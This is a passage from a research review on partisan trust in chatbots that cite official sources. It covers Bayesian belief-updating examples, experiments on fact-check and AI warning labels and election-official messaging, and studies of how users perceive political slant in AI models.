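Next, suppose a source that the reader considers hostile concedes a point in favour of the reader's party. The reader thinks the source would affirm only 60% of true claims that help the party, but just 5% of false ones. Of the 100 claims, it would affirm 24 true ones and 3 false ones, so the reader's belief in the conceded point rises to 89%. A concession from an opponent can therefore be more convincing than a statement from a trusted source.

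A chatbot adds a step between the reader and the source. Suppose the reader thinks it relays its source faithfully 70% of the time and otherwise affirms or denies at random. A trusting reader would then expect it to affirm a true claim 78% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%) and a false one 22% of the time. When the chatbot affirms a claim, this reader's belief rises to 70%, instead of the 86% it would reach if the source affirmed the claim directly. This much doubt is not unreasonable, given how often chatbots' citations fail to support their claims.

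| How the reader sees the source | Affirms true claims | Affirms false claims | Belief after hearing the source | Belief after hearing it through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| Doubted | 90% | 60% | 50% | 48% |
| Hostile, but conceding a point | 60% | 5% | 89% | 67% |

The chatbot narrows the gap between the trusting and the doubting reader from 36 points to 23, but only because the trusting reader learns less. A smaller partisan gap therefore doesn't always mean that anchoring is working.

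### Four predictions

If Republicans trust an official source less than Democrats do, they should also learn less from a chatbot that cites it, though the difference may be smaller than when they hear from the source directly. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same answer and naming the source to a random half. If naming the source does not reduce how much Republicans learn relative to Democrats, the prediction is wrong. A partisan difference in reactions to the answer would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because one party may just dislike the claim.

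For federal sources, the gap should reverse when the presidency changes parties. A chatbot that cites the bureau should persuade Republicans more than Democrats under Trump, and Democrats more than Republicans under the next Democratic president. The prediction is wrong if members of the same party are less persuaded under presidents of both parties.

Rholes and Wabitsch offer some early evidence. They showed everyone the same inflation forecast from the Federal Reserve. Among people with money at stake, Republicans learned more from it than Democrats did under Trump, but there was no clear difference under Biden, when a full reversal would have had Democrats learning more. Without money at stake, Republicans appeared to learn less under Trump. The differences were also small. Among people paid a flat fee, across both surveys, Democrats closed about 95% of the distance between their first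 guess and the Fed's forecast, and Republicans about 88%. Some of that movement may be due to a change in the format of the question, but it is far more than polls about trust would lead us to expect.

The machine heuristic, the habit of assuming that machines are more objective than people, should narrow the gap. A reader who suspects the bureau of bias may think a chatbot has checked the bureau's figure, even though an anchored chatbot only repeats it. If the doubting reader in the worked example thinks such a check would catch half of the bureau's false claims, that reader's belief rises to 67% rather than 50%.

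The evidence for this is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with warning labels on news. Among people with little trust in news organisations, labels credited to AI reduced trust in the news more than labels from other sources did. But in AP-NORC's poll, 41% said the results of AI chat programs are rarely or never based on facts, compared with 34% for reporting by the media.

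To test the prediction, researchers could give some people an official figure through a chatbot and others the same figure through a human. The heuristic is helping only if people who distrust the agency believe the figure more when it comes from the chatbot. A narrower gap between them and people who trust the agency isn't enough evidence, because an unreliable chatbot can also narrow the gap by making the trusting group believe the figure less.

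Finally, any political slant that users see in the chatbot's answers should add a second discount. The worked example assumed that the chatbot's errors were random. Suppose the trusting reader instead thinks that whenever the chatbot departs from its source, it affirms whatever helps the party it favours. The reader's belief in a claim that helps that party then rises to only 63%, instead of 70%. If the claim hurts that party, belief rises to 86%, the same as if the bureau had stated the claim itself.

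A fair test would keep the source and wording fixed and vary only the chatbot's perceived leaning. If people who consider it hostile change their beliefs as much as people who consider it friendly, even on claims that suit its supposed side, then its perceived leaning adds no second discount on belief. A study by He and colleagues found no such discount when chatbots corrected false headlines, but did find one for some true headlines. Even without a discount on belief, perceived slant could still make people less likely to use the chatbot.

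## Do people learn from sources they say they distrust?

Usually they do, though less than people who trust the source. In experiments, Americans who distrust fact-checkers believe a false headline less when it carries a fact-checker's warning, and Republicans become more confident in a county's vote count after an election official explains how it works. The effects often fade within weeks, and they are harder to find in everyday settings, where people can ignore a correction, than in surveys. Most of this research concerns fact-checkers and election officials, so it is only indirect evidence of how people react to a government statistic.

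### Warning labels from fact-checkers

Cameron Martel and David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied whether fact-checkers' warnings affect people who distrust fact-checkers. They first asked 1,000 social media users eight questions, such as how often they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. As in Pew's 2019 survey, Republicans trusted fact-checkers, even right-leaning ones, less than Democrats did, according to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). Republicans who did well on a reasoning test or knew more about news production were more distrustful than other Republicans.

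In 2021 and 2022, Martel and Rand ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. In ten experiments, participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that fact-checker warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative reductions, not percentage points, so if 40 of every 100 distrustful people would have believed a headline without a warning, about 35 would believe it with one. The warnings had some effect even on the quarter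 of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, as Bayes' rule predicts for readers who think fact-checkers are biased but still somewhat informative.

Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might heed a source they say they distrust. Some may have exaggerated their distrust to support their party. Others may trust fact-checkers to judge a claim correctly but not to choose fairly which claims to check. If so, a chatbot has an advantage, because the user chooses the question. People may also worry that sharing a post with a warning label will harm their reputation. Or the warning may prompt them to look at the headline again, in which case it hardly matters who issued the warning.

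The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the same label both warned people and told them that the warning came from fact-checkers.

### Do corrections backfire?

The fear that corrections make partisans believe a claim more strongly comes largely from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two experiments, the students most inclined to believe the claim believed it more after reading the correction. In one of these, from 2005, those students were conservatives and the claim was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Processing political misinformation* points out that a similar correction worked on conservatives in 2006.

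In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues against the popular reading of this work and reports that other researchers ran a much more extensive replication and found no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with those researchers on a study in which correcting a statement by Trump reduced false beliefs about crime, whichever candidate people supported. However, corrections are less effective on real political disputes than on other subjects, and the average effect in published studies may be too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

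Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who helped lead this reassessment, also tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The experiments took place in September and October 2020, and accuracy generally improved regardless of political affiliation, according to George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* (2021).

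Corrections had smaller effects when the subject was vaccines. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) tested corrections on 10,600 people in the summer of 2021. The corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with about 15% in the four-country study. Accuracy improved least among the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines. Corrections did not measurably increase willingness to be vaccinated, although the study could have missed a small effect.

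Both studies predate ChatGPT and used fact-checks by journalists rather than government records. They show that a correction can work in countries with very different politics, but not how people in those countries would react to their own statistical office.

### Labels from AI and labels from fact-checkers

Warnings on headlines were much less effective with Republicans than with Democrats in an American study of about 1,500 people (NYU Tandon, 2020). Participants said whether they would share 12 headlines, and the false and satirical ones carried a warning. When the warning came from fact-checkers, Democrats intended to share 61% fewer of these headlines and Republicans 19% fewer. When the warning was that "computer algorithms using AI" disputed the story, Democrats intended to share 40% fewer, but Republicans intended to share 8.1% more.

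A more recent experiment found almost the opposite ranking. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, the doctoral researcher Isolde Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed in September 2025. Each person saw 17 fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and 5 true. Each misleading post had an equal chance of carrying no label or one credited to fact-checkers, other users or AI. The "other users" label stood in for Community Notes, in which social media users write the corrections. Hegemann counted how often people reacted to, shared or commented on the posts.

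People engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. Labels reduced this by 1.8 percentage points on average. AI labels reduced it by 2.3 points and other users' labels by 2.1. The 1.0-point reduction for fact-checkers' labels was too small to distinguish from chance.

Those figures exclude 241 people who did not engage with any post. When Hegemann included them, the effect of fact-checkers' labels grew to 1.5 points and became statistically significant. So these labels may well have had some effect on Republicans, but not a reliable one. AI labels still did better than fact-checkers' by a little over a point. The advantage of other users' labels over fact-checkers' was less certain.

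To compare the two studies, the table expresses Hegemann's results as proportions of the 57.5% starting level.

| Who the label credited | Change in Republicans' intended sharing (NYU Tandon, 2020) | Change in Republicans' engagement (Hegemann, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −19% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| The public or other users | −6.7% | −3.7% |
| AI | +8.1% | −4.0% |

Hegemann (2025) had predicted that AI labels would do worse than fact-checkers' labels, so this result was unexpected. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, she suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. That would be an example of the machine heuristic, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. AI had also become far more familiar since 2020, when few people had used a chatbot.

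Other differences between the studies could explain part of the reversal. The earlier one asked people what they would share, and the most common reason they gave for sharing fake stories was that the stories were funny. Hegemann recorded what people did, and her posts repeated claims by a president most participants probably supported. That may be why all her effects were small.

Engagement is also a poor measure of belief, because a user can engage with a post by commenting "this is false" or believe it and scroll past. Hegemann's experiment is encouraging for AI as a messenger to Republicans, but it can't show that they learned more from AI than from fact-checkers.

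### Election officials explaining the count

Election officials are a closer match for an official record because they are responsible for the count they describe. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested messages from officials in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County on nearly 8,500 Americans after the 2022 midterms. *Can informational videos increase trust in elections?* (Kousser, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the project's results that videos explaining how officials protect the count can raise trust among Republicans, Democrats and independents, but don't always do so.

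Later experiments looked at which features of a message matter. For *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (2026), Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues worked with Stephen Richer, then the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona. Richer had explained the county's safeguards in a 2022 television interview, and he repeated nearly the same words in a studio for the researchers. In October 2024, they showed 4,538 Americans either one of the two videos or a car advertisement.

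Both videos raised confidence in Maricopa's vote count by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to 27 of every 100 viewers moving up one step. Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts. Independents moved slightly more, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

Richer is a Republican, and the experiment had no Democratic official for comparison, so it can't show whether Republicans listened because of his party, his office or the facts he gave.

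A second experiment by the same team compared levels of government rather than parties. The federal Election Assistance Commission had made a video about election safeguards, and California, Idaho and Iowa had each released a version with their own name and map. People who saw a state's version were more confident in that state's elections than people who saw the federal one, by about 0.16 on the same scale. The state may have been a more credible source, but its version was also more obviously about the state, which alone might explain the difference.

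There is otherwise little evidence on how a messenger's party affects persuasion. *Processing political misinformation* found that the source of a correction mattered less than its researchers expected. Republicans who did not support Trump seemed to respond best to a Republican correction, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards and said it needed replication. They also cite earlier work in which Republicans were unusually persuasive when they debunked rumours about health care, where people expected them to say the opposite.

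In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of unexpected messenger. Some participants read corrections from people speaking against their own side's interest. Others read a "prebunk", a warning that they might hear false claims about a coming election, along with facts about how officials secure the vote. More than 5,500 people in the United States and Brazil took part, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025).

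Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering election credibility in the US and Brazil* reports that both approaches worked in the United States, but that confidence held up better over time after the prebunk. The facts seem to account for most of the effect. In a comparison described by Scientific American, 19.5% of the control group's answers endorsed false statements about elections, against 12.3% among people who read the facts with a warning and 10.6% among those who read the facts alone. The last two figures were not significantly different. A friendly messenger can therefore help but isn't essential. That is encouraging for anchoring, because the source of an official record can't be changed to suit each reader.

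The form of the explanation matters too. In July 2024, Boudreau and colleagues tested posters and videos on 1,515 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the three posters had a detectable effect. A video saying that officials check each vote four times raised trust by 0.17 points, about twice as much as one that rushed through 48 safeguards. Videos may hold attention better than still images. A chatbot's written answer differs from both posters and videos, but the weaker result for the longer list suggests it should probably explain one or two safeguards well.

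Researchers disagree about how well corrections about election integrity work. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports large and lasting gains, but also reports that earlier corrections have largely failed to shift beliefs. Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. It is probably easier to raise confidence in one county's count than to persuade someone who thinks a national election was stolen that it was fair.

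### Why a corrected belief may not last or spread

Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment that Thad Kousser and colleagues ran in Houston, Texas, during the 2024 presidential campaign. They studied about 148,000 voters whom a computer model had identified as conservatives likely to be sceptical of elections. About half received videos, text messages, television spots, online advertisements and postcards explaining how officials enforce the laws that safeguard Texas elections. A month after the information campaign began, the researchers surveyed about 6,400 of the voters. The messages had not raised general confidence in elections or changed beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally, though they may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail.

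Forgetting can't fully explain the result, because the messages were still going out when the survey took place. Attention is a more likely explanation. Boudreau and colleagues paid people to watch their videos and checked that they had spent enough time on them and could recall the content, but voters in Houston could mute the television and throw away the postcard. The Houston voters were also more sceptical than a typical survey sample, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference was due to attention.

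Some field campaigns do raise trust. Before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, told some of 14,000 voters about bipartisan oversight of the count, and trust rose by 5 percentage points. But the message also had the unintended effect of lowering turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey think it may have made voting feel less necessary.

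When people do pay attention, much of what they learn fades. In the ten-country vaccine study, 39% of the gain in accuracy remained after two weeks, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they presented the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were better at recognising later that the headline had been corrected. A chatbot could likewise state the mistaken claim next to the official figure.

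Party leaders can also undo a correction by repeating the original claim. Nyhan's example is Barack Obama's birth certificate. When Obama released the full document in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once, but it had returned to its earlier level by 2012. The document was about as strong as official evidence can be, but people heard the rumour far more often than they saw the record.

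People can also accept a fact without trusting its source. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated their beliefs but said they distrusted the information that had changed them, or interpreted the new fact to suit their politics. In the election experiments, Richer's videos raised confidence in Maricopa's count but did little for confidence in elections elsewhere, so persuading someone of one figure probably won't be enough to make them trust the next one a chatbot gives.

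Many people never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, according to Nyhan. Avoiding the other side's outlets is only part of the reason. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined surveys with records of people's online behaviour and found that most Trump supporters encountered little content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections.

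A chatbot avoids part of this problem because its user has already asked a question. But the user first has to choose that chatbot, and stated distrust may affect that choice more than it affects belief. Answers to Martel and Rand's eight questions predicted who would choose to see fact-checkers' warnings. People who distrusted fact-checkers learned from the warnings when they saw them, but were less likely to choose to see them.

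## Do people in both parties see chatbots as politically biased?

People in both parties mostly see chatbots as politically biased. When researchers show Americans how chatbots answer contested political questions, Republicans see a left-leaning slant in nearly every major model, and Democrats see a milder one in most of them. Yet in surveys, the two parties report similarly low trust in chatbots for political information. Almost all the evidence on perceived slant comes from questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Researchers have largely not tested how people would judge an answer that reports an official figure.

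### Asking users to judge the slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers, whereas many researchers look for bias by giving the models a quiz. The answers came from 24 models, made by eight companies, and covered 30 political topics. People compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them, and said whether they saw a slant and in which direction. The study collected 180,126 judgements, and each model's score is the average of the judgements of its answers.

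In a simplified version of this scoring, "favours Democrats" counts as −1, "favours neither" as 0 and "favours Republicans" as +1. If 50 of 100 people think an answer favours Democrats, 15 think it favours Republicans and 35 see no slant, the answer scores −0.35. An answer would score zero if everyone found it neutral, but also if half the raters thought it favoured Democrats and half thought it favoured Republicans, so people can disagree widely about an answer that scores zero.

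When asked about the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because human life is always valuable, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw that answer as left-leaning. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that an answer from Google's Gemini scored as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

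On 18 of the 30 questions, users thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times as strong as Google's, which was the weakest. Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest, even though Musk promotes its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI. The average scores for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

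Republicans saw a left slant in the output of all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in the output of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. The researchers later repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. This time Grok had the most left-leaning score, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models.

People in both parties also rated slanted answers higher in quality when the slant suited their own party, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher still. This may partly be a halo effect, because someone who likes an answer for its clarity may also call it fair.

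Westwood and his coauthors then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent and used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. This reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future, though interest stated in a survey may not lead them to switch chatbots. The instruction concerned the models' stance rather than their sources, so a developer can apparently reduce perceived slant without citing official records.

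### Answers that both sides approve of

A chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion favours neither party, but it helps nobody. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding test than favouring neither party. Under their test, balanced approval, people on opposing sides of an issue must approve of the same answer at similar, high rates.

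Suppose a chatbot could answer a question about gun control in three ways. If it argues for stricter laws, 80% of people who want stricter laws and 40% of gun-rights supporters approve. If it refuses to answer, 45% of each group approve. If it sets out both cases, 70% and 68% approve. Refusing gets equal approval from the two groups, but we rule it out because more people in each group approve of setting out both cases. Of the two remaining answers, setting out both cases has the smaller gap in approval (2 points against 40), so it is the most neutral.

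Each answer has two approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, one from each side. The researchers discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between its two scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The study used 200 prompts on 20 issues, with nearly all the prompts taken from Reddit posts. Five models answered each prompt in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer that gave each side one short paragraph of equal length. The 7,434 American participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings.

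The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to people's positions on the particular issue, not their party.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
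| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with the liberal side, and GPT's had the largest gap. Grok's default answers look balanced on average, but both sides approved of them less than of the balanced answers. Grok's gap also varied widely by topic. Liberals approved more of its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

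The balanced answer ranked as the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side liked it only slightly less than an answer that argued entirely for their own view (0.68 versus 0.74 for conservatives, 0.69 versus 0.75 for liberals). When people rated fairness instead of approval, the gap was 2% or less. This suggests that most people don't insist on hearing only their own side, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build one chatbot for both parties.

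Some issues made it much harder to satisfy both liberals and conservatives. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer gave both sides instead of theirs alone, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these losses to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Even so, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both liberals and conservatives, and the best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70. On those two issues, most of the models' default answers were more popular with conservatives, so the overall liberal lean does not hold for every subject.

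Answers to politically or emotionally charged prompts, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially when the models answered in their default style. Accepting the premise of such a question annoys one side, while challenging it can seem like lecturing the person who asked. But the participants were judging replies to a stranger's question, and someone who had written the prompt in anger might react more strongly.

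### What people say about sources

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, and an AI model sorted the comments by theme. People strongly disliked only about 8% of the answers they read. Among the default answers they disliked, the most common complaints were that the answer was one-sided (49%), oversimplified the issue (43%) and ignored the user's perspective (26%). About a quarter complained that the model was advocating a policy instead of analysing it. When commenting on balanced answers they disliked, people complained of false balance in 10% of the comments and found the text unclear or incoherent in 20%.

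Of the comments on disliked answers, 10 to 12% objected to a lack of evidence or citations, depending on the type of answer, but only 1 or 2% objected to unreliable or biased sourcing. The models were limited to 150 words and weren't told to cite anything, so most answers probably gave readers few sources to object to. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind which sources an answer cites. An answer about crime that cited the Justice Department might have drawn many more complaints.

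Demand for sources was also modest. People disliked about 7% of the default answers, so they complained about missing evidence for fewer than 1% of all the default answers they read. Praise for evidence was more common, appearing in about 10% of comments on the default answers people liked. Unprompted comments may understate how much people care. When AP-NORC asked directly, only a fifth of adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

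The study's sample also has weaknesses. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and they were younger and more often female than the general public. The researchers had trouble finding enough conservatives and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more. Conservatives who take part in academic surveys about AI may well be more comfortable with chatbots than other conservatives are.

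### Why automated tests can disagree with users

Automated tests measure a model's answers under controlled conditions, without human readers. For example, in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 43 models to vote on 1,221 real bills as if they were members of Congress. They then analyzed the votes with the statistical method political scientists use for actual legislators, which places people who vote alike close together. They did the same with Supreme Court cases and voter survey questions.

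Most models scored as moderate overall because their strong positions in opposite directions cancelled out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on the next. A person reading a single answer sees only one of those positions. An automated test could therefore rate such a model as centrist even if users find it slanted on nearly every topic they ask about.

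Another problem with quizzes is that they force a choice. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that the political compass test, a popular online quiz, exaggerates the bias of some models, and that measured bias often changes with the wording of the prompt. When researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer. Users also respond to things a quiz doesn't record, such as an argument that a chatbot's answer left out.

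A model's leaning also depends on who seems to be asking. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers replaced politically loaded terms with the other side's terms, much as one person might write "death tax" and another "estate tax", and kept the question otherwise the same. That alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for closed models. When users stated their ideology, the answers moved towards it.

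This could make slant less visible in everyday use than in experiments. A conservative who has mentioned their politics may get a more agreeable answer than the ones Westwood and his coauthors showed to the public. Two people could also receive the same official figure with different framing, which is a problem for anchoring.

Sometimes another AI grades a chatbot's answers for political slant, and Hall reports that these ratings frequently diverge from the public's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A company that checks its chatbot with a grader like this could easily correct a slant that readers don't see, or miss one that they do.

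Human coders can reach different conclusions from the public too. In a June 2026 Washington Post test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood's study to six newer models, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's did so nearly as often, although users had scored DeepSeek's models as roughly neutral a year earlier.

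DeepSeek's newer model may really lean further left, but the 30-word limit probably matters too, since it leaves little room for a second argument. Anthropic told the Post that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The Post asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

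### Trust in chatbots by party

Surveys show almost no partisan gap in trust in chatbots, despite how much slant Republicans see in them. In October 2025, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 2,954 Americans how often they trust political information from different sources. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that about one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots most of the time or just about always. More than half of Democrats and roughly a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media that often.

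Later polls asked different questions and also found small differences between the parties. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) asked voters in June whether they trust AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterms, and most people disliked the idea regardless of party.

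| What people said | Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They trust political information from chatbots at least most of the time | Shin, October 2025 | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| They trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | The Center Square, June 2026 | 39% | 34% | 28% |
| They are not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | Verasight, March 2026 | 59% | 63% | 67% |

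The Center Square describes its figures as the shares who trust AI "a great deal", but they probably combine the two most positive answers, since 57% of all voters chose one of the two negative ones. That would help explain why the figures are so much higher than Shin's, which use the demanding standard of trusting something "most of the time".

Independents were the most sceptical group in both 2026 polls. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, in which 56% of independents said that neither AI tools nor candidates provide accurate information about candidates, compared with 36% of all voters. Another 36% of all voters thought the candidates were more accurate, and 14% thought AI was.

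Republicans may trust chatbots no less than Democrats do because they are comparing them with newspapers and television, which they trust very little. Democrats may also have reasons for distrust that are unrelated to political slant. A survey by a University of Wisconsin research centre, CCCR (2026), found that Democrats were slightly more negative about AI in general and substantially more opposed to data centres. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, found that people who see AI as a threat trust ChatGPT less, and that this relationship is stronger among liberals than among conservatives. So the two parties could have the same low level of trust for different reasons.

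People in both parties have little trust in chatbots, and the gap between the parties is small. The gap is large for some of the official sources that chatbots might cite, so a chatbot that names a federal agency might gain credibility with one party and lose it with the other.

### Do the models lean, or do the facts?

The left slant people see may come from models favouring left-wing positions, or from accurate answers that people read as left-wing because the facts happen to suit that side.

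On questions of value, the evidence suggests that chatbots do lean. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, a question no fact can settle. It also endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Westwood and colleagues argue that their results don't come from people mistaking facts for slant, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values and members of both parties saw the slant. In the headline experiment by He and colleagues, most participants could also tell whether a bot had been designed to lean left or right.

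GPT-5.4 wrote both the default answers, which liberals preferred by 0.12, and the balanced answers, which they preferred by 0.01. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so most of the 0.12 gap must have come from which arguments it chose and how it presented them.

But the agreement between the parties is weaker evidence of perceived bias than it looks. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that unemployment fell under a Democratic president. A Democrat could say this answer favours Democrats, and be right in a sense, without thinking it unfair. To tell whether people see an answer as biased or just favourable to one party, researchers would have to ask whether it is accurate as well as which party it helps.

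Some accurate answers will probably look biased too. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This could explain why Republicans see a stronger left slant than Democrats do in the same answers, but not why Democrats see a left slant at all. Hall told Harrison that a chatbot with a just-the-facts tone might strike people as biased, and planned to test this on questions where the facts are clear.

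None of these studies settles whether people in both parties would see chatbot answers based on official records as biased. The two large experiments deliberately focused on disputes about values, and the Post used the same kind of question. Automated tests don't involve readers, and people polled about trust aren't shown an answer to judge.

Balanced approval could even be a misleading test for factual questions. Stray and colleagues expect it to encourage accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they acknowledge this is unproven. If many supporters of a losing candidate reject a certified result, the answer with the most equal approval might be one that hints at doubts about the count. In the Post's test, Gemini's habit of balance led it to give arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for its resources.

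A better experiment would ask people to judge plain statements of official figures and certified results, half favouring each party. If people saw the statements as left-leaning even when the facts favoured Republicans, the cause would be the wording or the chatbot's reputation. If the perceived slant changed with the party the facts favoured, people would be treating the facts themselves as biased, and a more neutral tone would probably not help much.

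## Does perceived bias change what people believe and which chatbot they use?

Telling people that a chatbot is biased against their party makes it less persuasive, although they still learn from it. It is less clear whether perceived bias changes which chatbot they use. People tend to choose the politically friendlier of two chatbots, but most Americans who use any chatbot use ChatGPT, and there is little evidence that suspicion of political bias has driven many of them away. Nearly all of this research is American.

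### A warning before the conversation

Around the end of 2025, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026). Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers chose six such beliefs so that the list would not suit only one party, and 93% of the initial pool held at least one of them.

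The researchers asked people to choose between two opposing statements and say how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Each person then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade people of the economists' view without making up evidence. Afterwards people answered the same questions again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

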